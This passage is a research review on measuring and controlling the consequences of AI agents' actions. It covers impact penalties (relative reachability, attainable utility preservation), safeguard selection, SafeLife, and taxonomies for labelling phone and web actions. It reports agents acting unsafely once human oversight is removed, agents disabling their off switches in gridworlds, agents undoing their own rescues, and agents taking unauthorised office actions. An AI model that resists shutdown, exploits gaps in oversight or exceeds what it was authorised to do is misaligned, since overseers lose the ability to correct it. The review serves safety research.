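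Shang and colleagues used the dimensions to build a test. They started with 157 recorded agent tasks from five areas (programming, everyday applications, smart homes, the web and finance) and changed one dimension at a time, keeping the rest as similar as possible. This and other variations produced 1,249 test items, which they gave to 20 models. The leading models acted unsafely in 27–40% of cases where the user's request could not be carried out safely, and in 5–7% of cases where it could.

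Oversight had the largest effect on the models' behaviour. The researchers took cases in which a model had originally acted safely and removed the chance for anyone to review the action first. The model then acted unsafely in 45 of 86 cases. Increasing the number of people or things affected led to unsafe actions in 14 of 78. A classification based only on consequences would leave out oversight, because a leaked file does the same harm whether or not someone could have stopped the leak.

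However, while developing the test, human reviewers found that changing one dimension sometimes changed another. The published example of removing oversight shows this problem. In the original, a user asks an agent to check a customer list for sensitive data before sending it to a marketing agency. In the altered version, the user approves the sharing in advance, calls the list "standard marketing contact info", and is then unavailable. All nine models in the example shared the list. But the user's message had also changed who authorised the action and how sensitive the data sounded, so the lack of oversight may not fully explain the result.

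Three people labelled each of 243 model responses. Their agreement on whether an action was safe was reasonably good (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76), and a panel of AI judges matched the human label 79% of the time. Because these figures concern how the models behaved, they don't show whether two people would give an action the same rating for susceptibility or reversibility, which an organisation would need to know before using the dimensions as labels.

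### Multiplying likelihood by consequence

A host has to turn all these properties into one decision about whether to let a call proceed. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this by multiplying *p*, the probability that a call is wrong, by *c*, the consequence if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The consequence score starts from a fixed value for the tool and rises with the scope of the call, such as the amount of money or the number of records. A large refund can therefore score higher than a small one made with the same tool.

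Reversibility has a separate role. It determines which safeguards the host can use. The host can try a reversible change in a sandbox first, but it can't do that with a final payment, for which it may need a person's approval. Among the available safeguards, the system picks the one with the lowest total cost:

*J*(*m*) = *γ*(*m*)*pc* + *λk*(*m*) + *μq*(*m*).

Here *γ*(*m*) is the share of errors that safeguard *m* misses, *k*(*m*) is the computation it uses, and *q*(*m*) is the burden of interrupting people. The weights *λ* and *μ* set how much *k*(*m*) and *q*(*m*) count.

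Suppose each of three calls has a 20% chance of being wrong. The table uses illustrative consequence scores, with weights of 0.02 and 0.015 and the safeguard values that Zhang and colleagues assumed.

| Call | *c* | Cost of running it directly | Cost of an automatic check | Cost of the strongest safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.05 | **0.01** | 0.02 | – |
| Reversible edit | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.05 | **0.04** (sandbox) |
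| Final payment | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.10 | **0.06** (approval) |

The search runs without review, the edit is tried in a sandbox first, and the payment needs a person's approval. A system based only on the chance of error would treat all three the same way.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods in a simulation with no real agents, tools or raters. A system that used only the probability of error let at least one seriously harmful mistake through in 14.75% of tasks, and CASEL did so in 7.02%. Simpler rules did slightly better than CASEL. Ranking calls by *p* × *c* and giving the riskiest ones the strongest available safeguard lowered the rate to 5.82%, and ranking by consequence alone lowered it to 4.38%. However, those rules sent 12.6% and 13.8% of calls to a person, compared with 8.7% for CASEL. The main benefit therefore came from taking consequences into account, and CASEL's formula mostly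 saved people's time.

The result depends on good consequence scores. Halving all of CASEL's estimates of *c* raised the share of tasks with a seriously harmful mistake from 7.02% to 18.8%. Somebody has to supply those estimates for every tool, and in the simulation the researchers assumed they were roughly right.

When the simulation was run without reversibility, the harmful share rose to 15.53%. But the researchers also took away sandboxes and human approval in that version, leaving only automatic checks. Checking every call gave almost the same figure, 15.47%. The comparison therefore shows the value of stronger safeguards more than the value of knowing which actions are reversible. The simulation contained few actions that were irreversible but minor, like deleting the lunch menu, or reversible but severe, because reversible changes mostly had consequence scores between 0.15 and 0.70,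 and irreversible ones between 0.55 and 1.

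## Can impact be measured without naming a domain?

A host that multiplies likelihood by consequence needs someone to estimate the consequences of using each tool. AI alignment researchers have looked for formulas that don't need these estimates. Such a formula, called an impact measure, scores how much an agent changes its environment, whatever the environment contains, and a designer subtracts the score from the agent's reward. The best-known impact measures reduced side effects in simulated worlds, but their scores depend on how someone has described the world and on settings that a designer has to tune.

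### Why researchers wanted a general penalty

Impact measures come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The designer specifies what earns reward in a reward function. Suppose the function gives points for carrying a box across a room quickly, and a vase stands in the way. Unless the function also covers the vase, the agent gains nothing by walking around it. The designer could subtract points for breaking vases, but the agent would still have no reason to avoid harming the carpet, the furniture or the cat. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives an example closer to office work, in which an agent removing a computer virus should avoid deleting files unnecessarily.

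*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives two reasons to expect a general penalty to help. The first is that side effects may be more alike across tasks than the goals are. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but neither should knock over furniture. The second is that people already like their surroundings reasonably well, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. The second reason applies to a company's live database, but less so to a disposable test copy or to a customer list full of duplicates that somebody has asked the agent to tidy.

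The simplest general rule would be to forbid irreversible changes. Krakovna and colleagues object that an agent under this rule could never make an omelette, because it would have to break eggs. They use a penalty instead, so that a large enough reward can justify some impact:

total reward = *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *β* · *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁).

Here *r* is the reward for taking action *a*ₜ in state *s*ₜ at time *t*, and *s*ₜ₊₁ is the state that follows. The deviation measure, *d*, is how far that state is from the baseline state, *s*′ₜ₊₁, and *β* is the weight given to the deviation. The agent will cook an omelette if it earns 50 points for the dish and loses 5 for breaking the eggs, but it will walk around a vase if a shortcut through it saves 1 point and loses 5.

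### Choosing a baseline

Researchers have mostly used three baselines, and each can give the agent a bad incentive.

| Baseline | Comparison state | Possible bad incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent started | Block changes made by others |
| Inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had never acted | Undo its own success |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Leave its own mess in place |

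Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate the first problem in a gridworld, a simulated grid of squares. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer, while the agent earns its reward by walking to a goal square. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent with a starting-state baseline can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. On a shared drive, an agent with the same baseline would incur a penalty when someone else edited a file, and could reduce it by restoring the old version.

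The inaction baseline avoids this, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the penalty grows for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent does best by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting. An office agent that had rescued a file from a scheduled deletion could do the same by returning it to the deletion queue.

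Stepwise inaction penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it, so the agent gains nothing by breaking the vase later. On its own, this baseline misses delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, it has done no damage yet, and by the time the vase falls, the fall is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, once from the current state and once from the baseline, and compare the two futures.

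However, some offsetting is desirable. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Stepwise inaction with simulated futures penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, and does not reduce the penalty when it closes the door. People want the agent to close the door, because opening it was only a means to an end, but they don't want it to undo the rescue of a vase when the rescue was the purpose of the task. Neither baseline distinguishes between these two kinds of offsetting.

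One proposed fix is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done. Lindner and colleagues point out that this would give the agent an incentive to avoid being switched off, because shutdown would end the reward.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where letting go of the wheel would cause a crash. If impact is measured against that crash, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, stopping halfway through moving a company's database might leave neither copy usable. A designer could define inaction as "stay on the road" or "finish the transfer", but that requires naming the domain.

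### Relative reachability

One way to measure deviation is to check whether the agent can still return to the baseline state, much as the undo tests described earlier do for individual tools. A penalty based on this check is seriously flawed because it reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one.

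Krakovna and colleagues instead count how many states the agent can no longer reach. They first define the reachability of a state *y* from a state *x*:

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max over *π* of E[*γ*^*N*].

A policy, *π*, is a rule for choosing actions, and *N* is the number of steps it takes to get from *x* to *y*. E is the average over chance events, and "max" selects the best policy. The discount, *γ*, is above 0 and at most 1. When it is below 1, distant states count as less reachable. With *γ* = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. With *γ* = 1, distance doesn't matter, and *R* is the best available chance of ever reaching *y* from *x*.

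Relative reachability is the average loss across all states:

*d*(*s*ₜ; *s*′ₜ) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s*′ₜ; *s*) − *R*(*s*ₜ; *s*), 0).

*S* is the set of all possible states, |*S*| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state *s* in the set. For each state, the formula takes its reachability from the baseline, *s*′ₜ, and subtracts its reachability from the current state, *s*ₜ. Taking the maximum of that difference and 0 means that only reductions in reachability count.

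### One vase, three prices

Suppose a vase is either intact or broken, and the agent stands either left or right of it, giving four states. The agent can always cross the room, and it can break the vase but not mend it. With *γ* = 1, reachability is 1 for a state the agent can get to and 0 for one it can't.

| State | Reachability before the break | Reachability after the break | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
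| Intact, agent on the left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Intact, agent on the right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Broken, agent on the left | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Broken, agent on the right | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The break removes two of the four states, so it costs 2/4 = 0.5.

Now suppose the agent's model of the room distinguishes nine arrangements of the broken pieces, and the agent can sweep them from any arrangement into any other. There are still two intact states, but now 9 × 2 = 18 broken ones, making 20 in all. The break still removes only the two intact states, so its penalty is 2/20 = 0.1.

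The vase and the damage are the same under both descriptions, but the second penalty is a fifth of the first. If *β* is 10 and a shortcut through the vase saves 3 points, the agent avoids the vase under the first description, where the penalty for breaking it is 5 points, and breaks it under the second, where the penalty is 1 point. More detail can also raise the penalty. If the model distinguishes nine arrangements of flowers in the intact vase and only one kind of wreckage, breaking the vase removes 18 of 20 states, and the penalty is 0.9 before multiplying by *β*.

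The count also gives less weight to each additional object an agent destroys. In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues work through an example with two vases, in which breaking one carries a penalty of 0.5. By the same formula, breaking both carries a penalty of 0.75, so the second vase adds only 0.25. Each further vase adds half as much as the one before, and the penalty for breaking a hundred is just under 1. The measure still penalizes breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, but an agent that has already destroyed several irreplaceable files would receive very little extra penalty for destroying another.

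Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about, and learning those weights from human feedback. That could correct the penalty for breaking the vase, but it would reintroduce judgements about a particular environment. Researchers disagree about whether any useful measure can avoid such judgements.

### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures impact in terms of goals instead of states, because the same damage often interferes with many goals. Spilled paint affects anyone who wants a clean floor, and a broken machine affects anyone who wants what it makes. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a varied set of goals will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified that goal correctly.

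Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of extra reward functions, *R*₁ to *R*ₙ. The agent doesn't pursue these, and uses them only to calculate the penalty:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward the agent could collect under *R*ᵢ if it took action *a* in state *s* and then acted to maximize that reward, with later rewards counting slightly less. ∅ means doing nothing for one step, so the baseline is stepwise inaction. The formula takes the absolute value of each difference and adds these up over all the extra reward functions.

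Because rewards have no natural unit, Turner and colleagues divide by the total the agent could collect after doing nothing:

scale(*s*) = Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅).

The agent then learns from the adjusted reward

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* · penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*),

where *R* is the reward for its actual task and *λ* plays the same role as *β*. Suppose there are three extra goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Breaking a machine lowers the first to 4 and the second to 7, but raises the third to 12. The penalty is 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 and the scale is 30. With the researchers' default *λ* of 0.67, the action costs the agent about 0.25.

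Turner and colleagues penalise gains, such as the rise from 10 to 12, to deter agents from avoiding shutdown. An agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal than one that people have turned off, so a measure that counted only losses would not penalise it for doing so. However, as Krakovna and colleagues note, penalising gains can also discourage an agent from making changes that people want.

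Neither relative reachability nor attainable utility preservation (AUP) reliably penalizes an agent for reading a stored password. Relative reachability counts only lost options, and reading the password removes none unless the model of the world records what the agent knows. AUP also counts gains, but an agent that does nothing now could usually read the password a moment later, so reading it now barely changes what the agent can achieve.

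### What happened in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines and deviation measures in small worlds, scoring each agent from 0 for the unsafe behaviour to 1 for the best possible result. In the third world, the agent has to push a box aside to reach its goal. The shortest route leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer one leaves it movable.

| World | Score with no penalty | Combination that failed | Combination that worked |
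|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on a belt | 0.8 | Relative reachability with starting state: 0 | Relative reachability with stepwise inaction: near 1 |
| Vase on a belt | 0.98 | Discounted relative reachability with inaction: 0 | The same with stepwise inaction: near 1 |
| Box near a corner | 0 | Ability to return to the baseline, with any baseline: 0 | Relative reachability with any baseline: near 1 |

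In two of the three worlds, the agent with no penalty behaved well most of the time, and a badly chosen penalty caused the behaviour the researchers were trying to prevent. They designed these worlds to expose bad incentives, so the failures show what can go wrong but not how often.

Tuning also contributed to the successes. For each penalty in each world, the researchers tried eight values of *β*, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the best score. That score included whether the agent had caused the side effect, which the agent was never told. Choosing *β* this way required knowing which side effect to look for, even though the formula didn't name vases or sushi.

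Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds and changed one design choice at a time.

| Agent | Worlds failed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3 of 5 | Wedged a box in a corner, bumped into a person, disabled its off switch |
| AUP | 0 of 5 | – |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | 2 of 5 | Disabled its off switch, stopped a pallet on its way to a person |
| AUP with inaction baseline | 1 of 5 | Put a rescued vase back on the belt |
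| AUP that penalises only losses | 1 of 5 | Disabled its off switch |

The researchers generated the extra reward functions at random, and as few as five were enough in the box world. This is good evidence for their idea that actions that make one goal harder to achieve tend to make others harder too, at least in worlds with so few objects. But the agent that passed all five tests planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world, and a version that learned without such a model disabled its off switch.

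Relative reachability is also hard to scale because it compares every state with every other, so a world with a thousand states has a million pairs. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact calculation isn't practical beyond gridworlds and propose using a representative sample of states. AUP needs only one learned *Q* function for each extra goal.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) builds a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is alive or dead and changes according to how many of its neighbours are alive. These simple rules produce complicated patterns, and a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked squares or removing red patterns, then leaves through an exit. It earns nothing for green patterns nearby and can easily destroy them.

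To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley run each level with and without the agent and sample 1,000 later states from each run. They then calculate how much moving, adding and removing of green cells it would take to turn one run's average layout into the other's. They never give this score to the agent, because training on it would teach the agent only to protect green cells.

They first tried a simple penalty for each cell that differed from its starting state. The table gives results as percentages of the maximum possible, for levels where nothing moves on its own.

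| Task | Penalty per changed cell | Task score | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns | 0 | 48% | 35% |
| | 1.0 | 42% | 21% |
| | 1.5 | 26% | 13% |
| Remove patterns | 0 | 76% | 27% |
| | 1.0 | 70% | 19% |
| | 1.5 | 49% | 12% |

As damage fell, the agent also did less work. The simple penalty did much worse in levels where yellow patterns grow at random. On the removal task, a penalty of 0.5 reduced damage to green patterns from 28% to 23% but raised disruption of the yellow ones from 9% to 91%. As in the sushi problem, but on a larger scale, the agent interfered with changes it hadn't caused, destroying new growth to bring the level closer to its starting state. When the task was only to reach the exit past moving patterns, a penalty of just 0.1 cut the success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage.

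In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried AUP on four SafeLife tasks. These levels have billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds. The researchers used a single extra reward function, made by letting the agent wander at random and training a neural network to compress its observations into one number. They compared the AUP agent with an otherwise similar agent that had no penalty.

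| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns, with random growth | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

This is the strongest experimental result described here for a general penalty. Nobody told the agent about green cells, yet in three of the four tasks it either caused far less damage, or caused less damage and earned at least as much reward. In two of the tasks without random growth, the agent with the simple starting-state penalty caused less damage than the AUP agent but earned less reward. In tasks with random growth, the agent with the starting-state penalty usually earned no reward.

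The results leave some doubt about how well AUP works in new environments. The main comparison tested agents on the levels they had trained on. Side effects tended to increase as the researchers added levels, although AUP still did better than no penalty. Using four or eight extra reward functions made the results worse, the opposite of what happened in the gridworlds, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why. When they raised *λ* far enough, the agent stopped moving.

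### A big change isn't always a bad one

An impact measure scores the size of a change, but people mostly care whether the change is for the worse. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that runs a chemical plant. The agent is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases, compared with leaving the plant idle. Suppose one reaction releases a tonne of poison and another, equally productive, releases five tonnes of oxygen. The agent chooses the first reaction because it releases less mass. With a higher penalty weight *λ*, the agent might shut the plant down, but no value of *λ* makes it prefer the reaction that releases oxygen.

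The designer could measure toxicity instead of mass. AUP allows a similar change, because its extra goals can include keeping the river clean. Lindner and colleagues say that choosing those goals is an open problem, since a designer can overlook something in them as easily as in the original reward function.

Small actions can also have large but unimportant effects. A robot that walks across a room disturbs the air and might eventually change the weather, but people wouldn't mind unless the change caused a hurricane. A measure that compares detailed states of the world would penalise almost everything the robot does, and the problem gets worse as the robot becomes better at predicting consequences. A coarser description of the world helps, but somebody has to decide which details to leave out.

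Tuning *λ* doesn't reliably solve this. In their gridworld paper, Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of good values may be very narrow, so a single step down could take the agent from doing nothing to doing damage. They also suggest treating a high impact score as a reason to ask the designer for feedback. A host could likewise use the score to decide when to pause. The measure would then only have to find changes worth asking about, and a person could judge whether they were bad.

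### Sorting side effects by their properties

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) classifies side effects by seven properties instead of measuring them. The examples below come from the paper or are adapted from it.

| Property | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A car splashes pedestrians; a car misses a construction worker's hand signals |
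| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Marks on a wall; a broken vase |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | One road has puddles; every road has puddles |
| Frequency | Common or rare | A robot dirties rugs in a home full of them; a home with one rug |
| Stochasticity | Certain or a matter of chance | A box always marks the rug; a robot sometimes slips and scratches a wall |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | The robot's camera shows the scratch; the robot has no camera |
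| Exclusivity | Stops the task or doesn't | A car waits for seagulls that won't move; a car splashes someone and arrives on time |

The list applies equally well to cars, household robots and software, but the answers depend on the setting. Even reversibility means something different here than in the Reversibility Classes. Saisubramanian and colleagues count marks on a wall as reversible if anyone can repaint it, while Waghmare and Sufi's R1 applies only if the principal can restore the earlier state without help.

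Avoidability is a useful addition to the scales described earlier. A host can block a harmful call if the agent can complete its task another way, but if every route causes the side effect, somebody has to decide whether the task is worth the harm. Observability also complicates classification, because an agent may detect a scratch but have no information that people dislike scratches.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also compared ten methods for avoiding side effects, including relative reachability and AUP. They listed eight of the ten as designed for side effects that follow with certainty, and five as requiring the agent to observe the relevant facts. The methods were generally meant for problems that were significant but not safety-critical. For the worst outcomes, the authors expected developers to redesign and retest the system before using it.

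However, they saw a limit to testing in advance. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that emerged only after the product reached a region where people commonly lie on the floor. The vacuum cleaner was doing its usual job, and someone filling in a property table elsewhere would probably have left out the most serious entry.

### Impact measures and language-model agents

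An agent built on a language model works with inboxes, databases and people, and nobody can list all the states such an environment could be in. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) concludes that impact measures remain limited to relatively simple settings such as gridworlds, largely because measuring impact requires observing the state, which nobody can do completely in the environments where advanced agents work.

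*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a theoretical answer. It calculates an AUP-style penalty from the agent's beliefs about the state, by comparing how much of each extra goal the agent expects to achieve under two sets of beliefs. It also ranks caution about impact above the task, so no amount of task reward can justify a larger impact. This removes *λ* and the need to tune it, but the agent might never complete a task that requires some impact. The paper's results are proofs, and they can't guarantee that an agent's beliefs include the file that matters.

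The *Q* functions are hard to learn for an office or a cloud account, so a more practical approach replaces them with scores from other language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, tested an AUP-style penalty built from such scores in a text adventure game. It cut the rate of ethical violations from 21.5% to 10.9%, against a target of 10%. The formula was general, but it relied on scoring models that each had a named concern, such as harm or honesty.

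*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) stays closer to the original aim of naming no goals. Empowerment measures how much control an agent's actions give it over what happens next. The paper estimates it from records of agents at work, and uses the estimates to evaluate what agents can do, not to penalise side effects. Krakovna and colleagues had already explained why empowerment would make a poor basis for a penalty. An agent that destroyed the sushi and put a vase in its place might have just as much control as before, and would then receive no penalty for the loss of the sushi.

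Developers who train language-model agents have also used narrower penalties. *RLVP* (2026) recommends penalising specific actions that a program can check, such as running a destructive command or making a call before its preconditions hold. This is a return to the list of forbidden actions. If the penalty has too much weight, the agent settles on doing nothing useful, which the paper calls the "inaction trap". SafeLife agents had done the same under large penalties. To avoid this, *RLVP* rewards the agent for following the rule as well as for finishing the task, and starts training with a few demonstrations of how to do both.

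*Small agents should know what their tools do*, which reports experiments in training tool-using agents, notes that researchers have studied the consequences of these agents' actions mostly through evaluations. In its own experiments, none of the trained versions learned to ask when a held-out task didn't make clear which contact the user meant. A reachability penalty would do little to stop an agent from emailing the wrong person, because that closes off about as many states as emailing the right one.

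Recent evaluations tend to specify what counts as damage. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether a model will accept a stated loss to avoid killing an animal, whereas SafeLife measured only whether an agent destroyed things in its path. In HarvestBench, every model drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. Counting lost states couldn't show whether that difference is justified.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers wrote a fixed rule that checks the record of the agent's actions for anything the user hadn't authorised, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. Of 2,211 runs by 11 models, 15.2% included at least one unauthorised action. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with ambiguous instructions and averaged 8.4% on the others. It also varied by a factor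 of 4.7 between models that completed their tasks about equally often. This method measures side effects in office software much more directly than any gridworld does, but the researchers had to define the permitted changes separately for every task.

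## Do people and models assign the same labels in new settings?

Labelling agents' actions will remain slow if researchers have to define the permitted changes separately for every task. A shared scheme would help if people applied it consistently and a model that learned it in one setting could use it in another. The evidence for both is mixed. In a study of phone apps, pairs of annotators nearly always agreed on how much an action mattered but often disagreed on how reversible it was. On the web, a trained model did well on unfamiliar websites but missed a third of the most serious actions on unfamiliar kinds of website.

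### What an action on a phone can do

Zhang, Schoop and colleagues built a taxonomy for agents that operate phone apps in *From Interaction to Impact* (2025). They treat a series of taps and swipes as one action if it leads to a final step, such as pressing "Submit". Their first draft had five categories: the user's intent, the effect on the screen, the effect on the user, reversibility and frequency. They then held four one-hour workshops with a total of 12 experts in language models, AI safety and phone interfaces, all from one large technology company. Participants imagined a voice assistant acting for them while their hands and eyes were busy, and discussed which actions it should check with them before taking.

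The final taxonomy has ten general categories and, by the researchers' count, 35 specific ones.

| General category | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User intent | What the user wants to achieve | Buying something |
| Impact on the interface | What changes on the screen | Switching to dark mode |
| Impact on the user | Changes to the user's assets, knowledge, habits or privacy | A lower balance after a purchase |
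| Impact on other users | What others receive, lose or think | Sharing a contact's details without consent |
| Reversibility | How hard the action is to undo | Retracting a message within two minutes |
| Rollback effects | What undoing it leaves behind | Emails about a cancelled order |
| Idempotency | What happens if someone repeats it | Pressing "Save" twice |
| Statefulness | Whether the effect depends on other conditions | Extra checks when logging in to a bank from abroad |
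| Execution verification | Whether the user can tell that it worked | Turning off a garden sprinkler remotely |
| Impact scope | When the effects appear | A screenshot of card details that becomes a risk later |

Workshop participants found the most complications in the idea of "reversible". The draft had three levels, for actions that could be undone in one step, in several steps or only with outside help. Participants pointed out that some actions can be undone only before a deadline, as when a chat app lets people retract a message for only two minutes. Others become harder to undo with each stage. A customer can cancel an order before it ships, but has to return the goods afterwards. Undoing an action can also leave something behind, such as an earlier version in a shared document's history.

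Zhang and colleagues put the traces an action leaves behind in a separate category, so an action can count as instantly reversible and still leave traces. Waghmare and Sufi's R1 class, by contrast, requires exact restoration. A host that copied "reversible" labels from one scheme to the other could let an agent act without asking when it should have asked.

### Agreeing on the verdict but not the reasons

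To test the taxonomy, Zhang and colleagues had fifteen people record 250 actions that the participants thought could have real consequences. The participants used test accounts on virtual iPhones and chose from a list of 97 apps. The researchers added 1,319 recordings from two existing collections, which consisted mostly of browsing and searching.

Two annotators labelled each recording, and a third settled disagreements. They also rated each recording's overall impact as "minimal" if they would let an agent act without asking, "moderate" if they would want to confirm the action first, and "significant" if they would insist on doing it themselves.

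| What the annotators labelled | How often the first two agreed |
|---|---|
| Statefulness | 98.1% |
| Idempotency | 95.8% |
| Overall impact | 95.0% |
| Rollback effects | 90.5% |
| Impact on other users | 77.9% |
| Impact on the user | 69.4% |
| Impact on the interface | 62.3% |
| Reversibility | 55.5% |
| User intent | 51.6% |

Annotators could choose several answers for intent and for the three kinds of impact, which made agreement harder. They could choose only one for reversibility, so multiple answers can't explain why agreement there was only 55.5%.

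The 95.0% for overall impact is inflated because these percentages don't correct for chance agreement. About 85% of the usable recordings ended up rated "minimal". If the 95.0% covers all the usable recordings, two people choosing at random in the same proportions would agree nearly three quarters of the time. Correcting for this gives a kappa of roughly 0.8, which is still high.

People can agree on the verdict but not on reversibility partly because the verdict has fewer options. Two annotators might disagree about whether clearing a search takes one step or several, but both would let an agent do it.

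People can also give an action the same label for different reasons, so agreement in one set of apps doesn't guarantee agreement in another. Suppose an agent is about to message a user's manager. Two annotators label this "moderate" and want the user to confirm it first, one because the message can't be unsent and the other because it could change the manager's opinion of the user. If the app then adds an unsend button, the first annotator might no longer want confirmation, while the second still would.

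Zhang and colleagues also report that some annotators chose the same categories for an action but disagreed about whether its impact was moderate or significant.

A company that only wants to know when its own users expect a prompt could ask them directly. Reversibility labels matter more when nobody has rated the new environment and a host has to infer from an action's properties whether users would expect a prompt. These labels were also hard to settle in Waghmare and Sufi's review.

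The models in the phone study are now outdated. GPT-4 did best when given screenshots, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, matching the human verdict on 58.4% of the 209 usable new recordings. Answering "moderate" every time would have scored 49.3%. Without the taxonomy, GPT-4 scored 25.8%. Four of the five models, all but Gemini 1.5 Flash, improved with the taxonomy. The highest score on reversibility was 67.1%, although some of the models' "errors" may have been defensible, given how often people disagreed. Models also tended to overstate impact. For example, GPT-4 rated clearing a calculator's already empty history as significant.

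### Three labels for the web

*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, July 2025) uses a much simpler scheme. Each of the 4,939 actions in its dataset, which covers 193 websites, has one of three labels.

| Label | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Trivial effects that the user can undo at once | Following a link; typing a review without posting it |
| LOW | Minor, reversible effects on the user alone | Logging out; adding an item to a cart |
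| HIGH | Significant or irreversible effects, which may involve other people, money or the law | Posting a review; sending an email; deleting an account |

The HIGH label combines severity, reversibility and effects on others, so it doesn't show which of them applies. A public review is HIGH even if its writer can delete it the next day.

Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each website looking for actions that changed something. They could revise a label after seeing what an action did, so the labels depend partly on observed effects as well as on what a button appeared to do. To avoid causing harm, they performed an action only when its risk was otherwise unclear. Three reviewers then checked the labels. Zheng and colleagues give no rate of agreement between annotators, so the consistency of the web labels can't be compared with that of the phone labels.

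The researchers trained several small models on 1,982 of the actions. The best was a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes screenshots as input. They tested it on four sets of actions that weren't in its training data.

| Test set | Actions | Correct labels | HIGH actions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| New actions on familiar websites | 495 | 86.7% | 83.2% |
| Websites with little traffic | 143 | 84.6% | 86.0% |
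| Unseen websites in familiar domains | 650 | 87.8% | 90.2% |
| Unseen domains | 1,669 | 75.2% | 66.8% |

A domain here is a broad type of website. The training data covered shopping, travel, services, work and information, and the unseen domains were social media and entertainment. The model performed no worse on new websites in familiar domains, but in the new domains it missed 33 of every 100 HIGH actions instead of 10.

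Some of the missed actions may have received a LOW label instead of SAFE, and a cautious user could catch those by having the host pause at LOW as well. But the user would then also get a prompt for every item added to a cart. Zheng and colleagues consider even a 5% miss rate intolerable for actions involving money or legal commitments.

### Harder websites or failed transfer?

The model might have done worse on social media and entertainment websites because they are harder to judge, regardless of training. Scores from models not trained on WebGuard can help test this. Neither test set is closer to those models' training in WebGuard's sense, so any difference between their scores on the two sets should mostly reflect how hard the websites are to judge. The figures below are for models using screenshots.

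| Model | Correct: unseen websites | Correct: unseen domains | HIGH found: unseen websites | HIGH found: unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on WebGuard | 87.8% | 75.2% | 90.2% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 42.8% | 38.3% | 21.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 50.2% | 60.6% | 47.5% | 39.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained | 54.2% | 55.9% | 51.2% | 38.1% |
| o3, untrained | 54.9% | 62.0% | 50.8% | 38.7% |

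The three larger untrained models were more accurate in the unseen domains than on the unseen websites, so the domains were no harder for them overall. Most of the trained model's 12.6-point fall in accuracy therefore looks like a failure to apply what it learned to new domains. A different mix of labels in the two sets could also have affected these scores.

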